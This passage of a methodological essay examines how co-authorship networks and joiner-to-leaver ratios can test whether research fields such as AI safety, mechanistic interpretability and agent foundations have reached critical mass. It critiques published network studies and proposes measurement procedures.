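We can think of the epidemic as a network with a line from each researcher to everyone they would recruit. The field takes off if that network has a giant component. The share of the pool that eventually joins is given by the equation for the giant component in a random graph, with R0 in place of the mean degree. An R0 of 2 eventually brings in about 80% of the pool.

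A link in a co-authorship network shows that two people wrote a paper together, which doesn't necessarily mean that one recruited the other. Both may already be established researchers. The network can also miss recruitment, since a lecturer can recruit many students without writing a paper with any of them.

General relativity was already recruiting people faster than it lost them before 1959, but its co-authorship network was still too sparse to be connected in 1970. Relativists recruited through teaching and supervision, which do not appear in such a network. The same pattern occurred in economics, a larger field. According to figures from Goyal and colleagues, the number of authors in economics more than doubled between the 1970s and the 1990s, while most of them remained outside the largest component.

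The fellowship programme above would produce the opposite result. Fellows who share supervisors and workshops are likely to write papers together, so the field could soon have a giant component while its R0 was still 0.5. After the programme ended, most people would leave, but the cumulative network would still contain the giant component.

### A procedure

In the SIR model, the effective reproduction number is the number of people who join the field in a year divided by the number who leave, so it can be calculated without fitting a curve.

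1. For each year, count the newcomers (people with their first paper on the topic) and the departures (people with their last). Treat someone as having left after three years without a paper, then repeat with two and five.
2. Divide newcomers by departures. Leave out the most recent years, because nobody can yet tell who has left. One-paper authors count on both sides and pull the ratio towards 1, but they can't move it from one side of 1 to the other.
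3. Estimate how long people stay, using a survival analysis that treats those still publishing as unfinished cases rather than as departures. If the field is too young for this, use a range of values from older fields in the same discipline.
4. Calculate (1 + rL)(1 + rT) over the plausible range of T and L, and report the lowest and highest values.
5. Find out how the newcomers arrived. Acknowledgements and lists of fellows can show who came through a funded programme. Recalculate the ratio without them.
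6. Estimate how many potential recruits remain, or say that nobody knows. A ratio of 2 means little if most of the people who could join already have.
7. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the authors. In a field of 50 people, one laboratory's arrival or departure can decide the result.

Suppose a field grows from 68 active people to 88 in a year, with 35 joining and 15 leaving, a ratio of 2.3 joiners per leaver. If 24 of the newcomers came through a fellowship programme, the other 11 are too few to replace the 15 who left, and the ratio without the fellows is 0.73. The true ratio for an unsupported field is probably somewhere between the two, because some fellows would have joined anyway and others will recruit people after their fellowships end. Whether the field has critical mass therefore depends on how many of the 24 would have come without a fellowship.

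## Applying the test to AI safety and interpretability

Researchers have at least twice mapped the co-authorship network of AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Nobody appears to have mapped one for interpretability. The AI safety networks are still relevant to interpretability because many interpretability researchers work on safety, and any study of interpretability would run into the same problems as the AI safety studies.

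### Two hundred hand-picked papers

In the LessWrong post *What holds AI safety together?* (2026), Anna Thieser and a co-author, both social science PhD students at Columbia University, mapped who wrote 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of the 1,815 authors belong to one connected component. In a second map, where each point is an institution, 95.6% of the 363 institutions belong to one component.

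The students interpret the network as a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for a place where groups with different methods cooperate without merging. They argue that universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy while staying independent. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published the most papers, but elite universities had more ties to other well-connected institutions. A small group of people with several affiliations connects the network. Most of them moved between sectors in mid-career, so they play much the same role as the postdocs in Bettencourt and Kaiser's account.

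The evidence about these people is weaker than it looks. The students ranked authors by betweenness centrality, which measures how often someone lies on the shortest route between two others. More than 60% of the authors above the 75th percentile had several affiliations, compared with under 10% of all authors. But anyone with a single paper scores zero, because their co-authors are already linked to one another. Authors with several affiliations usually have several papers, so the comparison is partly between authors with several papers and authors with one.

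These percentages also suggest that few authors connect others, at most about one in six. If a full quarter of the 1,815 authors had scored above the 75th percentile, 60% of that quarter would be 272 people, more than 10% of all authors. The figures are compatible only if at most about 300 people scored above that level, presumably because everyone else tied at zero.

The papers must average at least nine authors each to produce 1,815 names. With teams that size, if people joined at random, the formula for team papers, f > 1/(2m − 3), gives a giant component once about one author in fifteen writes a second paper. If one in six did, about 95% of the authors would be in the giant component. The students' network is therefore roughly as connected as chance would make it.

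The true threshold is probably even lower, because author lists vary in length and the long ones have a disproportionate effect. If 190 of the papers had seven authors each and ten had 70, one author in 54 would need a second paper to reach the threshold. The students gave links from long papers less weight, but weights don't change who belongs to which component.

The students' way of choosing papers also raises the share. They started from landmark papers, searched Google Scholar for work by prominent researchers, and checked the results against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and a textbook's references. This method suits their aim of representing what practitioners regard as the canon, but a canon favours well-known people who write with one another and leaves out most of the small, separate groups.

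Readers of the post made similar objections. One thought 200 papers too few and listed fellowship programmes, which pair newcomers with experienced mentors, whose work the sample might have missed. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, and the reader estimated that adding all the programmes' papers would bring the total to 400 or 500. The reader also suggested that universities might look central only because the programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. Another reader noted that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, so the wider population is far larger than the canon.

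The students agreed that a larger, less selective collection would be an important check and said they planned to try one. They had avoided keywords because they feared distorting a fragmented, interdisciplinary subject. Thieser added that they had considered citations but could not find a convincing way to weight them in an area where posts and preprints appear so quickly.

A larger sample could move the share in either direction. Fellows usually publish with their mentors, so adding fellowship papers would mostly bring in people linked to the main component. Adding papers from the 5,000 that cite *Concrete Problems* would bring in many more outsiders. Neither change would reveal a transition, because the students mapped all eleven years at once, so their network doesn't show when the groups joined.

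### Safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, ran a repeatable search of 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They use "safety" mainly for research on controlling advanced systems and avoiding catastrophe, and "ethics" for research on present harms such as biased decisions.

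They dropped the 78% of authors who had only one paper. Among the other 4,564, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two people in the same community. Their separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) imply that only about half of the links would fall within one community if people ignored the division when choosing co-authors.

Part of this gap comes from how Roytburg and Miller sorted people. They labelled authors by the keywords in their papers, so a joint safety paper pushes both of its authors towards the safety label. Someone with only pure safety papers cannot have a joint paper with someone who has only pure ethics papers, since that paper would have to be both. The links between communities must therefore come from authors who have worked on both. These make up about half of the 4,564 authors, and Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each one to the side they leaned towards.

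They tested the result by shuffling the labels among authors. Shuffling also removes the built-in agreement between co-authors, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from that agreement. An analyst could find out by labelling each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together.

The same-community share rose as Roytburg and Miller removed the authors with the most co-authors, reaching 85.8% without the top 100, 89.7% without the top 200 and 90.7% without the top 400. This supports their conclusion that much of the linking between the communities depends on a few well-connected people.

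The abstract makes a stronger claim, that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. The matching figure in the results is for authors, not papers: the top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the two communities. That share is 86.4% when the community labels are shuffled and 77.0% when the links are randomly rewired. Most of the concentration would therefore exist however the authors were divided, because most short routes in any network with a few very prolific people pass through them.

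Roytburg and Miller also report that the routes through the top 1% vanish after they remove the 100 best-connected authors. But the top 1% is about 46 people, so removing 100 would take out nearly all of them, and the routes also vanish in both null models. Roytburg and Miller's comparison of distances is better evidence of a divide. In their data, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random, so the communities are somewhat further apart than chance would predict.

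Roytburg and Miller don't give the size of the largest component. About 22% of the original 20,690 authors have two or more papers, and the papers have at least about four authors each. At four authors per paper, a giant component forms once roughly one author in five has two or more papers, so the full network probably has one. If so, that component includes two communities that disagree about what the main problem is, and a connected network would again be poor evidence of shared concepts.

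### Counting interpretability papers

No one appears to have published a co-authorship study of interpretability, so nobody knows whether the area has gone through a transition. The existing figures are counts of papers and of people at events.

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) uses keywords to sort 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences into topics. The table gives its yearly paper counts for mechanistic interpretability and three topics of similar size. Scaling laws describe how a model's performance changes with its size and training data. Retrieval-augmented generation lets a language model look up documents before it answers. Flow matching is a way to train models that generate images and other data.

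| Topic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 |
| Scaling laws | 10 | 19 | 63 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 1 | 22 | 97 |
| Flow matching | 1 | 30 | 118 |
| All papers at the five conferences | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 |

Mechanistic interpretability grew almost eightfold in two years, while the conferences grew by 63%. Its growth is unusual for machine learning as a whole but ordinary for a fashionable topic. Khanbayov and Kurban call such jumps "topical phase transitions", but they mean a sudden rise in the number of papers, which doesn't show whether the authors are connected.

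They also looked for early signs of a jump, such as fast recent growth and a presence at several conferences, and tested them on topics from 2022. Of the 71 topics that showed all the signs, 19 (27%) had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all the topics they monitored. Interpretability in general grew 4.4-fold without showing all the signs, because it was too old to count as new. Mechanistic interpretability now shows all of them, and Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027, though their method's record makes this only a possibility.

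Specialist meetings have grown too. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, report that more than 600 people attended the workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2025. The next edition was at ICML, another such conference, in July 2026. NEMI, a regional workshop in New England, scheduled its third meeting for August 2026. Some of this growth reflects the growth of machine learning as a whole, since ICML (2026) received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier. Some attendees also come out of curiosity and never publish on the subject.

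An analyst who adds workshop papers to conference papers may count the same paper twice. According to the announcement *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, the workshop welcomes papers that ICML has already accepted or that are under review at NeurIPS. Counting both versions would credit some authors with two papers when they wrote only one, and a network becomes connected through authors who write more than one.

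### What counts as interpretability

Estimates of the number of mechanistic interpretability papers vary several-fold. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explaining AI models, all from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classed 19% of them, about 117, as mechanistic interpretability. Khanbayov and Kurban, using keywords, found 40 in the same two years at five conferences, including those three.

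Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, found even fewer papers in Web of Science, a general database. It listed 23 publications from 2024 under "mechanistic interpretability", against 1,963 under "explainable artificial intelligence". They say the phrase works badly as a search term because many relevant papers don't use it, and because researchers published much of the early work on blogs and forums, which databases leave out. The phrase also appears in other sciences, and most of the results in PubMed, a medical database, were about mechanistic explanations in medicine.

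Researchers in the area disagree about the word as well. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses:

- a narrow technical one, for research that makes a causal claim about how a model works
- a broad technical one, for any study of a model's internals
- a narrow cultural one, for a particular movement of researchers
- a broad cultural one, for all interpretability research

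They trace the confusion to a divide between two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) were already examining the insides of language models when a separate mechanistic movement emerged. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, when the movement began to engage with academia, the language researchers accused it of rediscovering their methods, and its members replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight. Researchers had used one of the disputed methods, probing, long before anyone called it mechanistic. Probing trains a simple classifier to check whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information.

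This history resembles the early stage in Bettencourt and Kaiser's theory, when separate groups work on related problems in different vocabularies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that previously scattered communities have increasingly converged under the term "mechanistic interpretability". If the theory is right, co-authorship between these communities should have risen as they converged. However, people can adopt a common name without working together, and Barez and colleagues did not measure co-authorship.

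Their own paper shows why the measurement needs care. Its 27 authors come from more than a dozen institutions and include Saphra, who had written about the divide two years earlier. That one paper creates 351 co-authorship links. Co-writing a survey is real contact, but it need not involve joint research. A few surveys like this could connect most of the prominent people in the area, much as a consensus statement would.

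### How to measure it

An analyst can adapt the general procedures to interpretability as follows.

1. *Build four collections, one for each of Saphra and Wiegreffe's meanings.* The narrowest would include only papers that change something inside a model to test a causal claim. The broadest would include feature attribution, an older approach that scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. A language model can sort the papers with yes-or-no questions, as Moshkovitz and colleagues' did. They checked only 25 answers by hand and agreed with 22, so an analyst should check several hundred.

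2. *Start the records before the name existed.* Barez and colleagues trace modern research on the insides of neural networks back to about 2014, and the "circuits" programme that gave rise to the mechanistic movement to 2020. Searches should include older terms such as "probing", "feature visualisation" and "BERTology" (research on the language model BERT). The analyst should add signed posts from blogs and forums, and count each project once, whether it appeared as a post, a preprint, a workshop paper or a conference paper.

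3. *Use links that expire.* The movement is only about six years old, so two years is a better main limit than five. The analyst should also report the cumulative network.

4. *Label the two communities by their earlier papers.* Sort authors according to what they published before 2020, and leave out those who started later. Then count the links between the language researchers and the mechanistic movement each year. Labels based on earlier papers avoid the problem in Roytburg and Miller's study, because the papers that create the links play no part in the labels.

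5. *Remove papers with long author lists, then surveys and position papers.* Limits of 20 and 10 authors would be reasonable. Surveys need a separate check, because one with eight authors from eight laboratories would pass both limits.

6. *Remove the fellowship programmes, one at a time and then together.* Several keep public lists of the papers they contributed to, which makes this practical. A mentor who supervises fellows from five universities connects people at all five, so programmes may account for many of the links between institutions.

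7. *Remove each large laboratory in turn.* Compare the effect with that of removing the same number of equally connected people from different places. Suppose 1,200 of 2,000 active authors are in the largest component. If removing a laboratory's 80 people leaves 700 of 1,920 (36%), but removing 80 similar people leaves 1,000 (52%), the network depends on that laboratory in particular.

8. *Compare with other topics.* Scaling laws have the most similar history, since they also began with about a dozen papers in 2023. Collaboration differs between areas of AI, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, which reports more firm-led, large-scale collaboration in language research than in general machine learning. Retrieval-augmented generation, a language topic, and flow matching, a general machine-learning one, would therefore make useful additional comparisons.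 To match the topics in size, the analyst can draw random samples of papers from the larger ones.

The comparison matters because any fast-growing topic in machine learning may have a giant component. If papers have five authors and 22% of authors write a second paper, as in Roytburg and Miller's data, randomly assembled teams would connect about 70% of authors. The figure would be lower for real teams because they repeat collaborations. Even so, an interpretability network will probably pass the simplest version of the test whether or not its researchers share concepts.

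### AI tools and author lists

AI systems that help with research may already be changing who appears on papers. The organisers of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, write in their 2027 call for papers that better AI tools are expanding the community of researchers. They have introduced a submission quota and new policies on co-authorship and AI use. This is only indirect evidence that author lists are changing, and no published study appears to have measured the effect on co-authorship networks.

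AI tools could make a field's co-authorship network more or less connected. If they replace junior collaborators, teams will shrink. In a randomly assembled network where 22% of authors have a second paper, cutting every team from five people to three would eliminate a giant component that had held about 70% of authors. But if the tools also let people finish more projects, so that half of all authors wrote a second paper, the giant component would contain 84% of authors even with three-person teams. Either change in the network would occur without any change in the researchers' ideas.

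Newcomers who write one paper with an AI system and no human colleague would enter the network as isolated points and lower the share. A quota that limits how much the most prolific people publish would also reduce connections. Cutting a laboratory head from ten papers to five, for example, would reduce that person's contribution to the threshold formula from 90 to 20.

Papers could also list AI systems as authors. ICLR asks organisers of workshops that accept AI as a primary author to say so in their proposals. If two hundred unconnected teams each listed the same system as an author, and the analyst treated it as a person, the teams would merge into one component. The analyst should therefore delete AI systems from author lists before building the network.

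These changes affect all of machine learning, so the comparison with scaling laws would partly control for them. The control would be incomplete if interpretability researchers use AI tools more than others or if the tools can speed up their projects more.

### Results for and against critical mass

The ratio of new authors to departing ones is the most direct evidence of critical mass. The network results help judge how much the field depends on particular supporters.

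| Measurement | Evidence for critical mass | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| New authors divided by departures, leaving out fellows | Above 1 for several years | Below 1, or above 1 only with fellows included |
| Number of active authors who aren't at the largest laboratories | Rising | Flat or falling while the total rises |
| Largest-component share with two-year links | Steady or rising as the field grows | Falling while the cumulative share stays high |
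| Removing one laboratory or programme | About the same effect as removing similar people elsewhere | The giant component breaks up |

A giant component in the cumulative network would not be evidence for or against critical mass. A rise in co-authorship between the language researchers and the mechanistic movement would not be either, although it would be good evidence that the two are becoming one field. A scattered network would not rule out critical mass, since economics recruited steadily while most of its authors were outside the largest component.

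Fellowships are hard to classify because some fellows would have joined the field anyway. An analyst can estimate how many by comparing fellows with applicants whom the programmes narrowly rejected. If most of the rejected applicants still published on interpretability, the programmes mainly speed up entry, and the analyst should count most fellows as ordinary recruits.

It can also be hard to tell whether a researcher has left the field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno planned their workshop partly around a debate between "pragmatic" researchers, who apply interpretability to specific safety problems, and "ambitious" ones, who hope to understand models completely. A pragmatic researcher may stop using the word "interpretability" while continuing much the same work, and an analyst who relied on that word would count them as having left. A researcher should therefore count as having left only when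 they have no recent papers in any of the four collections.

The most important figure will also not be available for some time. If three years without a paper counts as leaving, the latest year with a complete count of departures is 2022, when mechanistic interpretability still had fewer than 13 papers a year at the five conferences. Analysts cannot calculate the ratio for 2025, when the number of papers nearly quadrupled, until the end of 2028. A two-year rule would let them calculate it at the end of 2027, but it would wrongly count more people as having left when they are only between papers.

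## Applying the test to agent foundations

Interpretability is likely to pass the simplest version of the test, but agent foundations will probably fail because its researchers often publish alone and on internet forums. Failure could therefore reflect publishing habits rather than a lack of shared concepts.

### Publications, people and money

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of research agendas, counts ten outputs in agent foundations and shows nine. Six have one named author, two have more than one, and one is listed without an author. Cole Wyeth wrote or co-wrote four of the nine. The ten are not a full count. According to *Methodology*, a page on the survey's website, the compilers looked at papers and forum posts from the year to 30 November 2025 and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links across technical AI safety. They mostly left out private documents and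 chat servers.

The survey also names eight people who work on agent foundations, but only Alex Altair is a named author of one of the nine outputs. It lists writing by two of the others, Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, under neighbouring agendas. Starting from a list of people would therefore produce a very different network than starting from a list of papers.

In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, Altair (2025) explains why there are so few papers. Four fellows at Dovetail, Altair's research group, wrote eight LessWrong posts in about three months. Four of the posts explained existing research, two contained small original results and two gave opinions. None became a paper, because Altair did not think the fellows had results yet. Similar programmes do produce papers, but mostly from experiments that fit into three months, and progress in agent foundations seems to take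 longer. Altair also thinks the AI safety community around LessWrong publishes little in academic venues, and that this is mostly a mistake.

The four fellows worked on four different projects because Altair let them choose what interested them most. Altair later thought that some would have been equally happy with a project that allowed more collaboration. At least some of the solo work therefore resulted from how one person ran a fellowship, and is weak evidence of whether the fellows shared concepts.

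Few people work on agent foundations full time. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists three active organisations with the equivalent of eight full-time staff: five at Dovetail, two at CORAL and one at Orthogonal. That is 1.3% of the 620 in technical AI safety. The interpretability organisations it lists have 122 in total.

The same list has a fourth organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with ten staff and a closing date of 2024. But MIRI (2024) announced only that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. The list leaves out independent researchers because it counts people by organisation, so it shows the field losing ten people when some or all of them may still be in it.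 A commenter pointed out that the list also misses academics who don't call their work AI safety.

The main conference is not growing either. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* planned for 30 to 40 people, and Iliad planned for about 35 in 2026. Iliad warned applicants that space was limited, so the conference's size may reflect the room or the budget more than demand. Iliad expected 150 to 200 people at a broader meeting on mathematical approaches to AI alignment, scheduled for August 2026, with agent foundations as one of several topics.

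Nobody appears to have published a total for funding, but the known grants are small. Altair's fellowship received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on reducing catastrophic risks. Dovetail later won a grant from ARIA, a British government research agency, for a group of four to six people besides its two leaders. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a donor to another research programme describes large AI safety funders moving away from agent foundations. New entrants include Iliad, which announced a three-month fellowship in applied mathematics for autumn 2026, and AIXI Labs, which will study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, according to a notice on Matt Dellago's LessWrong page.

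With so few people, one grant could determine whether more people join the field than leave it. If 60 people are active and stay for four years on average, about 15 leave each year. One Dovetail group of four to six would replace roughly a third of them.

### Why the standard test would find no field

A work with one author adds no links. Suppose three-quarters of works have one author and the rest have two, roughly the mix in the survey's list. The paper factor ⟨m(m − 1)⟩/⟨m⟩ in the formula for team papers is then 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, compared with 4 when every paper has five authors. A giant component forms only if ⟨k(k − 1)⟩/⟨k⟩ is above 2.5, where k is the number of works an author has written. If everyone wrote the same number, each person would need to write at least four. With five-author papers, only one author in seven needed to write a second.

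Bibliographic databases also leave out forum posts. The network loses a link when a missing post has two authors. If a search found only half of all works, chosen at random, each person in this example would need at least seven. Leaving out a single-author post removes no links, and it can raise the largest component's share by dropping an isolated person. But the analyst is then left with a handful of people who write conference papers, and could easily conclude that there is no field to measure.

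The outputs in the survey provide little data. They name five authors, and only Wyeth and Marcus Hutter are listed as co-authors of the same paper, though one paper by Wyeth lists further co-authors only as "et al." Including the neighbouring agendas adds Michael Cohen to Wyeth's group, through a paper with Hutter, and adds two separate pairs, John Wentworth with David Lorell and Vanessa Kosoy with Alexander Appel. Whether these people belong to agent foundations is a matter of judgement, and each decision changes a large part of the network.

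### Sixty authors

Suppose an analyst selects 60 authors. One group has 20 people, another has 15, and the other 25 have only published alone. The largest component's share is 20/60, or 33%. Then a member of the first group writes a paper with a member of the second. The largest component now has 35 people, and its share is 58%.

The same paper lowers the fluctuation measure, S, from 4.2 to 0.4 and lengthens the average path between members of the largest component. Each signal normally serves as a check on the others, but here one paper changes all of them, so their agreement is not additional evidence.

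Random resampling can hide the problem. If the analyst repeatedly leaves out a tenth of the papers, the joint paper stays in nine times out of ten, so the merger looks stable. Removing papers one at a time shows that it depends on one collaboration.

Even the 33% is hard to interpret. A plain random graph of 60 people at its threshold would have a largest component of about 15, so a group of 20 is not clearly past the threshold. Only further growth could settle the matter, so it will stay unresolved if the field stays at about 60 people.

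### Theoretical fields can show a transition

A purely theoretical field can go through the transition without large teams. Cosmic strings and cosmological inflation both did. Bettencourt and Kaiser put their transitions at 228 and 114 authors, when the average author had only about two co-authors. The claim that theorists work alone, so their networks never become connected, therefore doesn't excuse a negative result for agent foundations.

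These two fields differed from agent foundations in how they published and trained people. Their researchers wrote journal articles and conference papers, which the databases covered, and they co-authored more as the fields grew. For 2005, the fitted densification formula gives an average of about three co-authors in cosmic strings and four in inflation. Bettencourt and Kaiser note that authors in such fields had similar training, whereas Altair, in *About this wiki*, describes agent foundations as interdisciplinary.

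Physicists also moved between universities as postdocs and published at each one. Dovetail has no office, and its fellowships last ten weeks, with some extended to a year. Its call for fellows asks for a write-up at the end of the ten weeks but warns that results usually take longer. Someone who leaves after one fellowship may have talked with the group several times a week and still have no joint paper with any of its members.

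The excuse is therefore better stated as a claim about publishing habits. People who write alone, on forums, and without a postdoctoral system will have a scattered co-authorship network even if they share concepts. General relativity's co-authorship network was still sparse in 1970, which gives this some support. Size may also be a reason. If agent foundations has about 60 authors, it is smaller than either physics field was at its transition, so a scattered network would not be surprising.

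### Reconstructing informal links

Bettencourt and Kaiser wrote in 2008 that if someone could measure informal exchange, such as discussions, "we would expect a qualitatively similar result". They had no data on this, but the historians who studied Feynman diagrams and general relativity reconstructed such links person by person. In general relativity, these links formed a giant component that did not appear in the network of joint papers.

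Agent foundations has a public record that those historians lacked. Altair's post *Agent foundations* has one author, so it adds no links to a co-authorship network, but it has 25 comments. Fifteen named accounts besides Altair's commented, including Wyeth's. However, the highest-scoring comment is from an anonymous account, and some of the named accounts use pseudonyms. A comment may also be a passing remark by someone who has never worked on the subject.

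Each kind of informal link needs its own rule, because each can go wrong in its own way.

| Link | When to count it | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | One person thanks another for comments on at least two drafts | People give thanks out of courtesy, and some helpers prefer not to appear |
| Forum comments | Each person has replied to at least two of the other's posts | A few prolific commenters connect almost everybody |
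| Shared workshop | Only together with another kind of link | One event connects everyone who attended |
| Supervision | A programme's records or both people confirm it | Programmes keep better records than informal mentors |

Workshops are the riskiest of these. If every pair of attendees counts as linked, a conference of 35 people creates 595 links and one component. Even much stricter rules would connect the people at some events. *AFFINE* (2026), written by the organisers of a seminar on the theory of AI alignment, reports that a month after the seminar its thirty participants were each still in touch with 7.3 of the others on average. In a random graph with that mean degree, the giant component contains more than 99.9% of the people.

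The organisers of this seminar describe the field as "pre-paradigmatic", and they asked participants to think about the whole alignment problem instead of trying to produce results. Some participants planned to work on governance or public communication and did not want to be researchers. So thirty people can form a dense informal network in a few weeks while the organisers think the field lacks a common framework. A giant component of informal ties is much easier to form than one of joint papers, and it is weaker evidence of shared concepts.

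The network of informal links might also never have gone through a transition. Bettencourt and Kaiser's account begins with separate groups that have not yet met, but many people in agent foundations came to it through the same forum. Altair noticed that one of the two main kinds of applicant to the fellowship already belonged to the LessWrong community. If the informal network was connected from the start, as the co-authorship network of peridynamics was, there is no transition that could be dated.

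An analyst could reconstruct the network as follows.

1. Make the list of people first, from the authors of papers and posts, including posts by a single author. Don't use conference attendance to decide who is in the field, because people selected that way already share an event.
2. Match forum accounts to people, by asking where necessary. Report how many accounts remain unmatched, and leave them out of the main result.
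3. Record the date and the evidence for every link. Have two people apply the rules to the same sample and compare their decisions.
4. Choose one concept and trace how each person who uses it learned it, as the historians did for Feynman diagrams. "Natural latents", Wentworth and Lorell's proposal for what makes a concept one that different agents would share, would be a good choice. Then check what share of these links the public record contains.
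5. Apply the same rules to a group of LessWrong authors of the same size who write about something else. If they are equally well connected, the links show membership of a forum.
6. Remove each forum, programme and organiser in turn, and report how the largest component's share changes.

Some errors will remain. Interviewees forget people, or remember the ones who later became well known. Only people whom the members trust can see private documents and chat servers, and an analyst with that access is probably part of the community under study. Records are also more complete for recent years, because recent programmes publish lists of their fellows and early conversations left no trace. The network could therefore seem to become denser when only the records had changed. Databases that start too late cause the same error.

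### Two readings of a negative result

If agent foundations turns out to have no giant component, the field may not have formed yet. Researchers in the area provide some evidence for this. Dovetail wrote in its call for fellows that nobody is an expert in agent foundations, and Altair reported in 2025 that three years of research had not produced a result. Alternatively, the field may exist without showing up in co-authorship data, because people take up one another's ideas without writing papers together.

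Checking whether people use definitions and theorems from groups other than their own would separate these explanations. This is easy to see in mathematical work, since a proof either relies on someone else's theorem or does not. An analyst could list the definitions and theorems that agent foundations researchers published before 2023, then look for later papers and posts that use one in a new definition or proof. Only uses by people outside the original group should count, and praise or criticism should not. If such uses are common and increasing while the co-authorship network stays scattered, the field exists and the test has missed it. If they are rare even among people who meet and comment on each other's posts, the field has probably not formed.

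A few cases of this kind already exist. Dovetail's fellows read Wentworth's posts on natural latents together, along with a paper on factored space models, a theory of cause and effect, by Scott Garrabrant of MIRI's former team and others. Reading these works doesn't count as using them, but in its call for fellows Dovetail also proposes solving an open problem set by Wentworth and Lorell and adapting a theorem by Richens and colleagues. The theorem shows that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment. According to *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks and discussion*, the fellow Santiago Cifuentes was due to present extensions of it.

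Two of the six example projects in the call start instead from older results in information theory and dynamical systems theory. Every mathematical subject borrows from older ones, so the analyst should count these projects separately. A researcher who builds only on a theorem from 1983 shows that established mathematics is useful, but not that agent foundations has concepts of its own.

There will be few cases, and one new paper could change a rate calculated from a dozen. The analyst should publish the full list so that readers can judge each case, and make the same count for cosmic strings in the years before that field reached 228 authors. If theorists there were using results from other groups while their network was still scattered, then reuse can come before a giant component, and agent foundations might be at that stage. If they started only after the network joined up, a scattered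 network in agent foundations would be stronger evidence that the field has not formed.
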